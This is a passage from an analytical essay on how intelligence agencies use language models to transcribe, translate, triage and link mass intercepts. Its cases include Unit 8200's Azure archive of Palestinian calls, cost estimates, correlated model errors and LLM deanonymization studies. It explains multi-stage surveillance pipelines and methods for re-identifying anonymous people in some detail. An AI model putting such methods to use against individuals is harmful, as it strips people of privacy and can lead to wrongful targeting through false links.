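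Bank customers also know they are talking to a machine and try to make themselves clear, unlike two smugglers who have known each other for years. The results for intercepts in the same languages would probably be worse, at least for a system that has not been adapted to them.

The scores in both tests probably understate what the best models can do at the end of 2026, because several of the systems tested were no longer new. Agencies can also train models on their own recordings, which resemble the calls they want to transcribe far more closely than YouTube does, so they may well have better systems than anyone has tested in public. The Cipher Brief's figure of more than 90 languages for the NSA doesn't indicate how well the agency handles each one.

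Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on how the transcript will be used. Suppose each word has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A three-word phrase would then be transcribed correctly only 34 per cent of the time (0.7³), but a one-word place name mentioned three times would be correct at least once 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3³). The transcript would therefore be fairly good for searching but poor for quoting. In practice the errors are not independent, because a system tends to get an unfamiliar surname wrong every time. Specialist vocabulary causes the same problem. In the military recordings that Tu and colleagues collected, the best systems got 12 per cent of key terms wrong in English, though only 2 per cent in Chinese.

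Some transcription errors are hard to spot by reading the transcript. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) noted in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* that Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences that nobody spoke, including violent language. Such errors are especially serious for an agency that searches transcripts for threats. An analyst can guard against them by listening to the recording, and an agency can run two different systems and have a person check the passages where they disagree.

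### How well models translate it

Emails and text messages need no transcription, so a model can translate them directly. With speech, any mistake in transcription carries over into the translation. Tu and colleagues tested the two steps together by having four systems translate the same YouTube recordings from 11 languages and regional varieties. They scored the results with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. A good translation that uses different words loses points, so a score of 32 does not mean that 32 per cent is correct. BLEU is more useful for comparing systems.

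For translation into Chinese, an American general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and a Chinese one, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, both averaged 32. Dedicated translation tools did much worse, with Microsoft's Azure service scoring 20 and Meta's older SeamlessM4T scoring 9. The best scores for individual source languages ranged from 42 for Vietnamese to 25 for Emirati Arabic. The gap between Vietnamese and the Arabic dialects is roughly what one would expect from the transcription results.

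A translated call can also mislead even when every word is correct, because sarcasm, boasting and everyday religious phrases read differently in another language. None of the public tests measures whether a model can tell a threat from a joke, which often depends more on the speakers' history than on their words.

### Radio intercepts in Ukraine

Russian troops who invaded Ukraine in 2022 often talked over unencrypted radios, and hobbyists put some of the traffic online. That spring, Primer, an American company that sells AI tools to intelligence analysts, said it had adapted its software to process these broadcasts. The software removed noise and music, transcribed and translated the Russian, and highlighted statements relevant to the fighting. Primer's engineers retrained some of the models to recognise soldiers' slang for vehicles and weapons.

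This is a supplier's description of its own product, with little information about how accurate the transcripts were. The traffic was also newly intercepted. The description is therefore reasonable evidence that companies could automate the whole chain from radio signal to translated text four years ago, before ChatGPT existed, but weaker evidence of what a state could get from radio recordings stored for years.

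### Unit 8200 and the archive of Palestinian calls

Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, is the best-documented case of an agency building a very large store of calls and using language models to read it. Most of the account comes from a joint investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, the Hebrew-language site Local Call and the Guardian. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. Microsoft later confirmed parts of the reporting.

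#### The archive

The idea dates from 2015, when Palestinians with no known links to armed groups carried out a wave of stabbings in Israel and the West Bank. Yossi Sariel, then an intelligence officer responsible for the West Bank, concluded that watching known suspects was not enough. One officer who served under him described the alternative as "tracking everyone, all the time". When Sariel took over Unit 8200 in 2021, its own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. Late that year he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won support for a separate area within Azure, the company's cloud platform.

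From 2022 the unit stored calls from millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank, aiming for "a million calls an hour". It typically kept the audio for about a month, and longer if it wanted to, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Cloud Used by Israel's Unit 8200 for Palestinian Surveillance*. Officers could therefore go back to the calls of someone who had not been a suspect at the time, much as the NSA's analysts did in the Bahamas.

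Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the unit used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza and to support arrests in the West Bank. Several said it had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives. One officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it searched the archive for an excuse.

By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, which the Guardian equated to about 200 million hours of audio. Some of that data may come from other units, since dozens of them bought cloud services from Microsoft. At a million calls an hour, a month's collection is 720 million calls, which would have to average nearly 17 minutes each to fill 200 million hours. The total therefore probably includes recordings older than a month, data from other units, or both. Mednick and colleagues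 had earlier reported for the Associated Press that the Israeli military as a whole was storing more than 13,600 terabytes with Microsoft in July 2024.

#### The models

+972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* describes how Unit 8200 was already using small language models on its intercepts before it tried to build a large one. The small models sorted messages by type, transcribed spoken Arabic, translated it into Hebrew and made it searchable. One model picked out people whose words suggested "troublemaking". Another system rated text messages by how dangerous they seemed. Commanders who knew no Arabic could read intercepts without waiting for the unit's linguists, and sources said arrests became much more frequent as a result.

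The large model began as a response to ChatGPT in late 2022. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who led the project, said in a 2024 public lecture that his team had at first hoped to replace intelligence officers with AI agents. But OpenAI would not let the unit install its model on a closed internal network, and the models then available could handle only standard Arabic, the language of news and official documents, not the dialects people speak.

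Palestinians, like other Arabic speakers, learn standard Arabic at school and use a dialect at home and on the phone. The two differ in everyday vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. Developers train language models mainly on text from the internet, where standard Arabic dominates and transcripts of private conversations hardly exist. Unit 8200 had millions of such conversations. To train a model, it gathered all its spoken-Arabic text in one place, about 100 billion words, including Lebanese as well as Palestinian dialect, according to sources quoted by Arab News. The unit also trained the model on armed groups' military terms, The Jerusalem Post reported. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, reservists from large technology companies supplied the expertise the unit had lacked.

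At 9,000 words an hour, 100 billion words is about 11 million hours of talk. Most of it had no intelligence value. A source gave the example of someone phoning a friend to say that they are waiting outside the school. But such calls help a model learn how people speak, so an agency can use them to build a tool for reading the rest of its stockpile. A rival without those recordings cannot easily copy that tool. This advantage may shrink as commercial models improve. By 2026 the best public systems got only 14 per cent of words wrong in Syrian speech, which is closely related to Palestinian, though the recordings came from YouTube rather than phone calls.

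The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the investigation could not establish whether it had gone into use. Nobody has published a test of its accuracy. The Israeli military declined to answer specific questions about the model and said only that professionals oversaw its use of technology to ensure accurate intelligence.

An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that the army used Azure to transcribe and translate calls, texts and voice messages. Officers are supposed to have an Arabic speaker check the translations, which means someone must also open the original audio or the full transcript. Another officer said he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The military said AI made its intelligence more accurate and had often reduced civilian casualties.

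Sources in the West Bank told +972 Magazine that accuracy was not their most pressing concern there, because a vague suspicion was often enough to detain somebody without trial. An army that makes arrests on weak evidence can get a lot of use from a poor transcript, so this case doesn't show that the models are accurate enough for an agency that has to tell a president what a foreign minister meant.

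#### The denials and Microsoft's withdrawal

Microsoft at first said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, and that it knew of no surveillance of civilians or collection of their calls on its services. The military said that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data, and never had.

On 15 August 2025, nine days after the Guardian published its report, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's account, including the use of AI services and of cloud storage in the Netherlands. This finding is hard to reconcile with the military's denial. Microsoft cut off the storage and AI services concerned, and Smith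 said the company did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, did not change these findings. The investigators studied Microsoft's business records but did not look at the stored data, to protect the customer's privacy, so they could not say how many calls it contained. The Decoder criticised the company for leaving that question open. According to IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, the general manager of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary left, and Microsoft put the subsidiary under its French management.

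The practical effect on Unit 8200 may have been small. Microsoft cited press reports that the Israeli defence ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud, and Microsoft still sells the ministry other AI services, including translation. But The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October 2026 that the restrictions were making it harder to authenticate six recordings in a US prosecution over the October 2023 attack. Any agency that rents storage and models runs the risk that its supplier will cut off access, as happened to Unit 8200.

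### What it would cost to read 200 million hours

The Dutch servers' contents are a convenient basis for estimating scale, whatever share of them is really phone calls. At 150 words a minute, or 9,000 an hour, 200 million hours of talk is 1.8 trillion words. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 1.33 tokens a word, the total is about 2.4 trillion tokens.

At 20 cents per hour of audio, roughly what the cheaper commercial services charged in 2025, transcription would cost $40 million. Having a model read the transcripts once would cost another $12 million at $5 per million tokens, and having it write notes a twentieth as long would add $3 million at $25 per million tokens. Those token prices were towards the top of the range for leading models at the end of 2025. The total would be $55 million.

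Li and Ray's figures for newer models allow a rough check on the reading cost. They had models compare two short transcripts of each utterance and grade the difference. This cost 4 cents per thousand utterances with GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest OpenAI model they tried, and $1.62 with GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive. If an agency cut the whole archive into pieces of the same length, it would have about 167 billion pieces, which would cost $7 million to process with Luna or $270 million with Astra. Reading whole calls should cost much less than $270 million, because the agency would not have to repeat its instructions every four seconds.

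The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the second row, which changes both prices.

| Assumption | Total cost |
|---|---|
| As above | $55 million |
| The agency uses its own machines, at 2 cents per hour of audio and 10 cents per million tokens | $4 million |
| Transcription costs $1 per hour of audio | $215 million |
| Arabic takes 3 tokens a word | $74 million |
| The model reads everything ten times | $190 million |
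| Only a tenth of the data is phone calls | $5.5 million |
| The data is all calls, but compressed, so there are 2 billion hours | $550 million |

The last row is based on how the figure of 200 million hours appears to have been calculated. Storing that many hours in 11,500 terabytes works out to 128 kilobits a second, the rate of uncompressed telephone sound. The same disks would hold about ten times as many hours at 13 kilobits a second, the rate of a standard mobile call.

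A large intelligence agency can afford even $550 million, and a small one can afford most of the other figures. Microsoft expected to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from Unit 8200 over five years, according to +972 Magazine, so storing the calls probably costs more than having a model read them once. Classified networks would raise the price, since an agency cannot send its intercepts to the cheapest public service. Time is not a serious obstacle either, because a thousand AI chips would finish the archive in about six weeks if each transcribed 200 hours of audio an hour.

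There is too much audio for linguists to listen to all of it. The FBI used to plan on each linguist getting through 1,000 hours a year. At that rate, 200 million hours would take 200,000 linguists a full year. At $100,000 each, they would cost $20 billion, more than 300 times the cost of the machines.

Linguists would still have to check whatever the models marked as important. If that were 1 per cent of the audio, they would have to listen to 2 million hours, which would take 2,000 people a year and cost $200 million. Because machine reading is cheap, an agency's spending depends mostly on how much material the models flag and how many of the flags are false alarms. The low price also weakens the head-start view a little, because a state with the recordings and a decent model for the language does not need a superpower's budget to catch up.

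## Can models find the messages that matter and connect them?

Even with good transcripts, an agency has far more text than its analysts can read, so it has to rank or filter the material, which is called triage. It also has to connect records, because many messages are important only when read alongside others. In public tests, language models link records about the same person far better than older software. They pick out relevant documents only about as well as methods from a decade ago, but with much less human labour.

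### How triage works

A search can be judged by its recall, the share of the important items it finds, and its precision, the share of the items it returns that are important. Medical researchers, who need to find every study of a treatment, write some of the most careful keyword searches, joining many terms with "and" and "or". On one collection in *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025), such searches had a recall of 72 per cent but a precision of only about 3 per cent. Those searches also had the advantage of standard terms, which scientific papers use and smugglers on the phone do not.

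Searching by meaning begins with an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that a model computes for each message. Messages with similar meanings get similar lists. The model converts the analyst's question into a list in the same way, and the computer measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

**a** · **b** means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. If each list is treated as an arrow, |**a**| and |**b**| are the arrows' lengths. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. A search for "moving weapons across the border" can therefore return a message about getting rifles over the river. The agency computes each message's embedding once and can then compare any new question with millions of messages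 in seconds.

This first step is fast but crude. It will probably group a call that uses "the wedding" as code for an attack with calls about real weddings. So a small model next reads each message that the search returned and discards those that are clearly irrelevant. A stronger model, which costs more to run, reads the remaining messages together with earlier calls between the same people, and might detect that nobody mentions a bride. It gives each message a score and identifies the passages the score is based on. Finally, an analyst opens the original recordings, starting with the highest-scoring messages.

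*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest public equivalent, a system that finds the anonymous online account belonging to a known person. The system summarised each account, used embeddings to pick the 100 accounts most like the person, had a cheap model choose one of them, and had a stronger model check the choice and state its confidence. When both methods were tuned so that 99 per cent of their answers were right, embeddings alone found 4 per cent of the accounts and the full system found 45 per cent.

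Later steps cannot recover what an earlier step discards. In another of the group's tests, the embedding search put the right account among its top 15 for about 80 per cent of people, so even a perfect model choosing from those lists would have missed the other 20 per cent or so. An agency can reduce such losses by passing more messages to the next step, but reading the extra messages costs money.

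The NSA used a simpler form of triage before it had today's models. Mark Segal, then its director of research, described it in GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis*. A trained person labels some documents as important or unimportant, and a program learns from those labels to sort a much larger collection. This works well if the agency has plenty of examples and wants more of the same. A language model can also work from a written description of something nobody has found before.

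### Why rare messages are hard to find

If 1,000 messages in a stockpile of 100 million matter, a filter with 95 per cent recall will find 950 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, it will also wrongly flag about a million of the other 99,999,000. Only about one flagged message in 1,050 will matter.

The filter still cuts the reading by 99%. The FBI's planning standard is 50,000 pages per linguist a year. If each message counts as a page, reading the whole stockpile would take 2,000 linguists a year, and reading the flagged messages would take 20. An agency might well spend 20 linguist-years to find 950 important messages about a rival's nuclear programme, but it could not do so for every question an official asks.

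Two more passes with the same error rates would remove almost all the false alarms if the errors were independent. About 857 important messages (1,000 × 0.95³) and 100 unimportant ones (99,999,000 × 0.01³) would be left. One linguist could check all of them in a week, and nine out of ten would be important. However, the two extra passes would discard about 93 important messages that the first pass had kept.

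An agency can also use metadata to narrow the search first. If it selects 100,000 messages sent by people of interest, and these include 500 of the 1,000 that matter, a single pass returns 475 important messages and 995 false alarms. About a third of the results are then important, compared with fewer than one in a thousand before. The agency misses the other 500 important messages, including any from people it has never heard of.

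Important messages are easier to find in old material because the agency knows what happened next. In 2019 an analyst had to guess which of a million callers would matter. By 2026 some of them have become ministers or been arrested, and the analyst can search for their old calls by name or number, which is much easier than guessing in advance. Hindsight helps least with secrets that have not come out, because the analyst has no later event to guide the search.

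### When models make the same mistakes

A message that wrongly gets flagged on the first pass is more likely to be flagged on the second, so the errors are not independent. For example, two friends planning an ambush in a video game sound much like two fighters planning a real one, and any model that reads only the transcript may flag their call.

In the next table, a certain share of the first pass's false alarms get through every later pass. The rest still have a 1 per cent chance of getting through each one. The last column uses the FBI's standard again.

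| Share of false alarms that mislead every pass | False alarms after three passes | Share of results that matter | Time for one linguist to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90% | 1 week |
| 0.1% | 1,100 | 44% | 2 weeks |
| 1% | 10,100 | 8% | 11 weeks |
| 10% | 100,100 | 0.8% | 2 years |

Even a small overlap removes most of the gain in precision. With one misleading message in ten, the third pass removes fewer than 9,000 of the 109,000 false alarms that remain after the second.

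The table assumes that the three passes make independent errors, which leaves 857 important messages. If all three miss the same 50, 950 survive, so shared misses do no harm in a series of filters. But they are a problem when an agency runs several models side by side and keeps every message that any of them flags. A second model would catch 95 per cent of the important messages the first missed if their errors were independent, but none if their errors were identical.

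Models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would have matched only a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

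In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84 per cent, worse than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. All 15 were wrong on 1.6 per cent of the questions, or about one in 63. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong on only about one question in 33,000, even if each model had been wrong half the time.

Neither test shows which row of the table an agency should expect, because neither used yes-or-no decisions about rare messages. But they do suggest that using a second company's model to check the first is a weak safeguard. Giving the later pass different information is a better safeguard. For example, the two friends' phone records might show that both were at home on the night of the supposed ambush.

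### Tests on legal documents

Lawyers face a similar problem when a court orders a company to hand over every document relevant to a case. In 2026 the American law firm Redgrave compared two ways of finding them, using 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. A document was relevant only if it concerned obeying or breaking federal rules on marketing drugs and handling controlled substances, so reviewers had to use judgement.

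One method was a language-model tool, Relativity's aiR, which worked from written instructions. The other was a team of 24 people, helped by older software that learned from their decisions and chose what they should read next. An expert who saw neither result judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. Keeling, who co-wrote the study, reported in *Results Are In*, an article on Relativity's website, that the language model took 18 hours of lawyers' time and the team took 1,123.

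Measured against the expert's judgements, the language model had 88 per cent recall and 29 per cent precision, while the team had 64 per cent recall and 39 per cent precision. Because the sample contained so few relevant documents, the model's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 94 per cent. By these figures, the model flagged about 160 of the 927 irrelevant documents, a false-alarm rate of 17 per cent. At that rate, a filter on the imaginary stockpile would return 17 million unimportant messages.

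The false-alarm rate on real intercepts should be much lower, because many of the irrelevant opioid documents were nearly relevant, while most phone calls have nothing to do with any intelligence question. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) cites an older test on 569,034 emails, of which typically 0.6 per cent were relevant. Reviews in that test reached 67 to 88 per cent precision with 69 to 87 per cent recall, which implies false-alarm rates of roughly 0.05 to 0.25 per cent. The 1 per cent in the example is therefore not obviously too high or too low. However, the relevant emails in that test were still 600 times as common as the important messages in the example.

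Cormack and Grossman also reanalysed Redgrave's data and concluded that the language model's lead came mostly from an unfair comparison. The older process's result counted only documents that the team's lawyers had approved, whereas no person had screened the language model's. When Cormack and Grossman applied the lawyers' decisions to both, recall was 64 per cent for the older process and 60 per cent for the language model. A decade-old method that learned from 2,000 of the lawyers' decisions did about as well as the language model and ran in eight seconds on ordinary computers, after less than an hour of preparation. Cormack and Grossman helped develop that method, so they are not neutral, but Redgrave gave them its data and their calculations are simple.

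With a language model, an analyst can describe what to look for in the intercepts and begin the same day, an advantage the comparison does not capture. The older method would first need examples from earlier finds, because 2,000 messages chosen at random from the imaginary stockpile would almost certainly include none of the 1,000 that matter.

An earlier study, *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, tested the same tool on 1,600 documents from one company's past legal case. The tool achieved 89 per cent recall and 85 per cent precision, though its results were less consistent when it sorted documents by specific issue.

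#### Measuring what the filter missed

The human team in the Redgrave study checked its own work by sampling documents it had set aside. The check indicated 100 per cent recall, but the true figure was 64 per cent. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that when a reviewer wrongly rejected a document, the software learned from the mistake and the check could not detect it. The mistakes became apparent only when the expert judged documents from the entire collection.

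An intelligence agency could hardly copy that solution. After the first pass over the imaginary stockpile, 50 important messages remain among 99 million discarded ones, so an analyst would have to read about two million to expect to find one. The agency could instead plant known important messages in the stockpile and count how many the filter finds. But somebody once recognised those messages as important, and the filter may do worse on the kind that nobody has recognised.

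People also disagree about what is relevant. In earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman collected, when two professionals reviewed the same documents, the ones both chose made up only 16 to 35 per cent of the ones either chose. When an expert reviewed the same documents twice, the overlap was 60 to 81 per cent. Redgrave's expert looked again at 151 documents that he had rejected but the model had flagged, this time with the model's reasons. He changed ten to relevant and, according to Cameron, six more to borderline. Nobody checked whether his first judgements had been wrong or the model's reasons had merely persuaded him. Intelligence analysts would probably disagree at least as much as these reviewers, since the importance of a call often depends on what else the analyst knows.

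### Tests that link people across datasets

Narayanan and Shmatikov showed years ago that they could identify anonymous Netflix users by comparing the users' film ratings with public ones on another site. That method needed structured data, such as a table of films and scores. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could do the same with ordinary writing.

The researchers needed people whose accounts they could already connect, so that they could check the answers. They found 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts and mixed these accounts with about 89,000 others. In two further tests, they split each Reddit user's comments into two artificial accounts and tried to match the halves. The table shows how many matches each method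 found with its threshold set so that 99 per cent of its answers were right.

| Matching task | People to match | Accounts to search | Adapted Netflix method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45% |
| Reddit comments from before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | Near 0 | About a third |
| Film comments in different Reddit communities | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 3% |

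The film test was hardest because the models had only people's opinions of films, and nearly half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At a looser threshold of 90 per cent precision, the system matched 3 per cent of the users who had one film in common and 48 per cent of those with ten or more. An agency would probably see a similar pattern, with good results for people who appear in hundreds of calls and poor results for those who appear in two.

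Success fell slowly as collections grew. At 90 per cent precision, recall on the LinkedIn task fell from 68 per cent with 1,000 accounts to 55 per cent with 89,000. The researchers projected recall of about 27 per cent for 100 million accounts, but that extrapolates to more than a thousand times as many accounts as they tested.

In these results every person had an account to find. Usually an agency does not know whether a caller appears anywhere else in its records. Let π be the share of people who really have a match. The precision is then

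π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

TPR is the share of people with a match whom the system matches correctly, and FMR is the share of them whom it matches to someone else. FPIR is the share of people without a match whom the system matches to someone anyway. If a system has a TPR of 45 per cent and an FMR and FPIR of 0.5 per cent each, 99 per cent of the matches it gives are correct when everyone has a match. That falls to 47 per cent when one person in 100 has a match, and to less than 1 per cent when one in 10,000 does. This is the same base-rate problem as with rare messages.

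Lermen and colleagues reported that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their system could still find at least 9 per cent of matches at 90 per cent precision by answering only when very confident. That would require no more than about one false match for every million people without a match, but their test included only 5,000 such people. Even with no false matches among those 5,000, the true rate could be several hundred times too high. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates are unreliable when matches are this rare.

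#### From artificial accounts to real interviews

Other researchers have tried to identify people from transcripts of conversations, which are more like phone calls. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with identifying details removed. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used ordinary models with web search to link 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published research. Scientists are unusually easy to find because they describe their projects and then publish them. Two 2026 studies ran similar searches on all 1,250 interviews and found verifiable evidence of identity in a much smaller share. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* reports 53 cases, about 4 per cent, and Wen and Li's *AgentDoxx* reports 43, about 3 per cent.

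Wen and Li then had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages, so they knew every correct answer. The five best set-ups identified 47 to 48 per cent of the people, and two of those used open-weight models. When the right person's name appeared in the search results, the models recognised it 91 per cent of the time. The search was harder, and even the best set-up retrieved the name for only 53 per cent of the interviews.

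The models' confidence ratings also helped to identify which names were correct. Among the six strongest set-ups with web search, only 18 to 45 per cent of all proposed names were correct. When Wen and Li kept only the names marked as high confidence, 89 to 97 per cent were correct. An agency could use these ratings to decide which links an analyst should see first, but it would have to test them for each model, because some other models' high-confidence names were often wrong.

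All these people had left information about themselves on the public web. Most people in an agency's intercepts have not described their careers on Reddit, so they are harder to identify from their words alone. But the agency has phone numbers, locations and years of private conversation, none of which the researchers could use.

### Fusion and how one false link spreads

In an invented example of fusion, a man tells a warehouse manager in a 2021 call to expect "the engineer" on Thursday. Metadata gives the two phone numbers. The man later changes his number but keeps his handset, which has its own identifier, so the agency can follow him to the new number. In another call, somebody uses his surname, and a model has to decide whether a differently spelled surname in a visa application is the same name.

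The agency then puts everything it knows about the man and the warehouse in chronological order. A satellite picture from that Thursday shows three trucks in the yard. Location data bought from a company that collects it from phone apps shows one phone travelling from the airport to the warehouse that morning. The phone probably belongs to the engineer, and the agency can now search its stockpile for every call he made.

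Software could do some of the work of finding and connecting messages before language models. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that older systems, such as Palantir's Gotham, mostly joined datasets through identifiers that appeared in both, such as a name or phone number. Analysts first had to sort the information into categories. Language models can process reports and transcripts without this sorting, and can suggest that two texts concern the same person based on what that person said and how they said it. They do not replace the older method, since a shared handset identifier is usually better evidence than a similar way of speaking.

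According to Just Security, several branches of the US military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. US Special Operations Command bought location data from apps including a Muslim prayer app with over 98 million downloads. This much purchased data gives a model more chances to confirm a link, but also to mistake a coincidence for one.

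Each step in the warehouse case could be wrong. If there are five steps, each independently 95 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is 77 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is only 33 per cent. Readers can't see this uncertainty if a report states only the conclusion.

False links also spread, because software that groups records usually assumes that if A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. Suppose the man in the 2021 call sold his handset to a taxi driver, and the agency holds 40 records about each of them. One wrong link through the handset merges the two files and falsely pairs each man's 40 records with the other's, making 1,600 false pairs. The driver's passengers then appear to be the suspect's associates, and their phones may attract attention too. A model that summarises the merged file will write a fluent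 account that treats the two men as one person.

Models do not always treat contradictions as warnings, so they may miss the mistake even when the merged man appears to be in two cities at once. On a set of 143 interviews, average accuracy in identifying the speakers fell from 75 to 34 per cent when Wen and Li replaced true details with false ones. Several models identified details that did not fit, but attributed them to transcription errors and kept their original candidate. That was often right in this test, but transcripts of real intercepts contain many genuine errors, and a model could explain away the evidence against a false link in the same way.

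Models that fail to find the right person often name someone else. When the correct name was in the search results but a model did not choose it, the model named a wrong person 82 per cent of the time. Even at 99 per cent precision, a million links would include 10,000 false ones. An agency can limit the damage by storing the evidence and a confidence level with every link, so that an analyst who finds a false link can also find and undo everything that depended on it.

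### What agencies report about their own results

David Imbordino, who heads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, told a conference in Washington in September 2026 that "volume has always been a problem" and that AI could help analysts get "to the nuggets" sooner. He also expected analysts to use AI to evaluate scattered pieces of information together. He was mostly talking about the future, and DiMolfetta quotes him as saying the agency was "looking at how to use an AI where we could triage so much more". Segal had said earlier that the NSA's researchers measure how well such tools work in pilot studies, but neither official gave any results.

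The CIA has described OSIRIS, its tool for open sources, in more detail. Thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it by May 2024, according to *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024). It runs on several companies' models, and its summaries include notes on their sources. Ewbank stresses that OSIRIS does not produce finished intelligence. She describes models that combine intercepts, imagery and human-source reports as a future development.

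Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told Bajak that such models were good at looking for "the needle in the needle stack", but that analysts had to know with certainty where each piece of information came from. He would not say whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on classified networks. The number of users suggests that analysts find OSIRIS convenient, but it does not measure how often the summaries leave out something important. Public articles are also easier to summarise than private calls.

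The most impressive published figures come from Sable Spear, a US Defense Intelligence Agency project on the trade in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. In 2019 a contractor, Rhombus Power, used AI to search data, mostly from the internet and dark web, for the trade's Chinese suppliers. Bajak reported that, compared with human-only analysis, the search found twice as many companies and 400 per cent more people (five times as many) engaged in illegal or suspicious business. The project's head, Brian Drake, also claimed that it identified 900 per cent more illicit activities, in Defense One's *Military Scientists Harness AI To Fight Synthetic Opioids* (2019).

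The baseline for these increases is unclear. Drake gave the same percentages to Defense One while describing how the project had grown since it hired contractors about four months earlier, so they may compare the project with its own earlier results rather than with analysts who had the same data and time. The accounts also give no starting numbers, so the 400 per cent increase could be from five people to 25, or from 1,000 to 5,000. None of the accounts reports how many of the people and companies turned out to be involved in the trade.

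Drake told Defense One that "we're turning out so many targets we can't action it", but added that law enforcement could use the results to focus on a network's leaders. A list could be too long to act on because the search found many real targets or because it produced many false alarms, and someone would have to check the names to find out which.

The fentanyl data also differed from intercepts. Drake explained in DVIDS's *Defense Intelligence Agency uses artificial intelligence to confront opioid crisis* that traffickers hide from the police but have to advertise so customers can find them. People on a private call have no such reason to make their meaning clear to a stranger.

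## Can encrypted intercepts be opened years later?

Transcription, search and fusion need readable text or sound, so they do not work on encrypted traffic. Encrypted traffic has become a much larger share of what agencies intercept since Snowden's disclosures in 2013. Most experts expected that agencies storing it to decrypt later ("harvest now, decrypt later") would need a large quantum computer, which does not yet exist. But in 2026, AI agents helped people break longer keys than anyone had publicly broken before, and unreleased models found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies that own those models have not disclosed which encryption is affected or how badly, so any conclusion about stored traffic is partly inference.

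### How two computers agree on a key

Most encrypted connections combine two kinds of cryptography. The first is a fast cipher that scrambles the messages using a secret key shared by both ends. Nobody has published a practical way to read messages in the standard ciphers without that key. The second is used to agree on the key, which a browser and a website that have never been in contact must do over a line that somebody may be tapping.

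Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a key that an eavesdropper cannot work out. A computer picks a private number and calculates a public number from it. The calculation is easy, but working back from the public number to the private one should take longer than anyone can wait. A session, meaning one continuous connection such as a visit to a webmail site, begins with a short "handshake" in which the two computers use public numbers to arrive at a session key.

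An agency that records the session has the handshake as well as the encrypted messages. If it can one day work out a private number from the handshake, it can calculate the session key just as the original computer did and decrypt the messages. The recording's encryption stays the same while computers and methods of attack improve. But if the agency stored only metadata, or began recording partway through the connection, it has no handshake to attack.

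### Long-term keys and forward secrecy

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring. Anyone can multiply 61 by 53 to get 3,233, but finding 61 and 53 from 3,233 takes longer, and the difference becomes enormous when the number has hundreds of digits, as it does in an RSA public key. Until the early 2010s, in most secure web connections, the browser made up a secret, encrypted it with the website's RSA public key and sent it. The website kept the same key for a year or more, so anyone who factored the number in that key, or stole the private key, could open every session recorded in that time.

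Forward secrecy is a design in which each session has its own temporary key. Both computers generate new private numbers for the session and delete them afterwards. The website still has a long-term key, but uses it only to sign the handshake, which proves that the website is genuine. Someone who obtains that key can impersonate the website from then on, but cannot use it to open old recordings. Large websites began to adopt forward secrecy around 2011. In 2018, version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, dropped the old RSA method. Most forward-secret connections have relied on elliptic-curve mathematics, which gives strong protection with fairly short keys.

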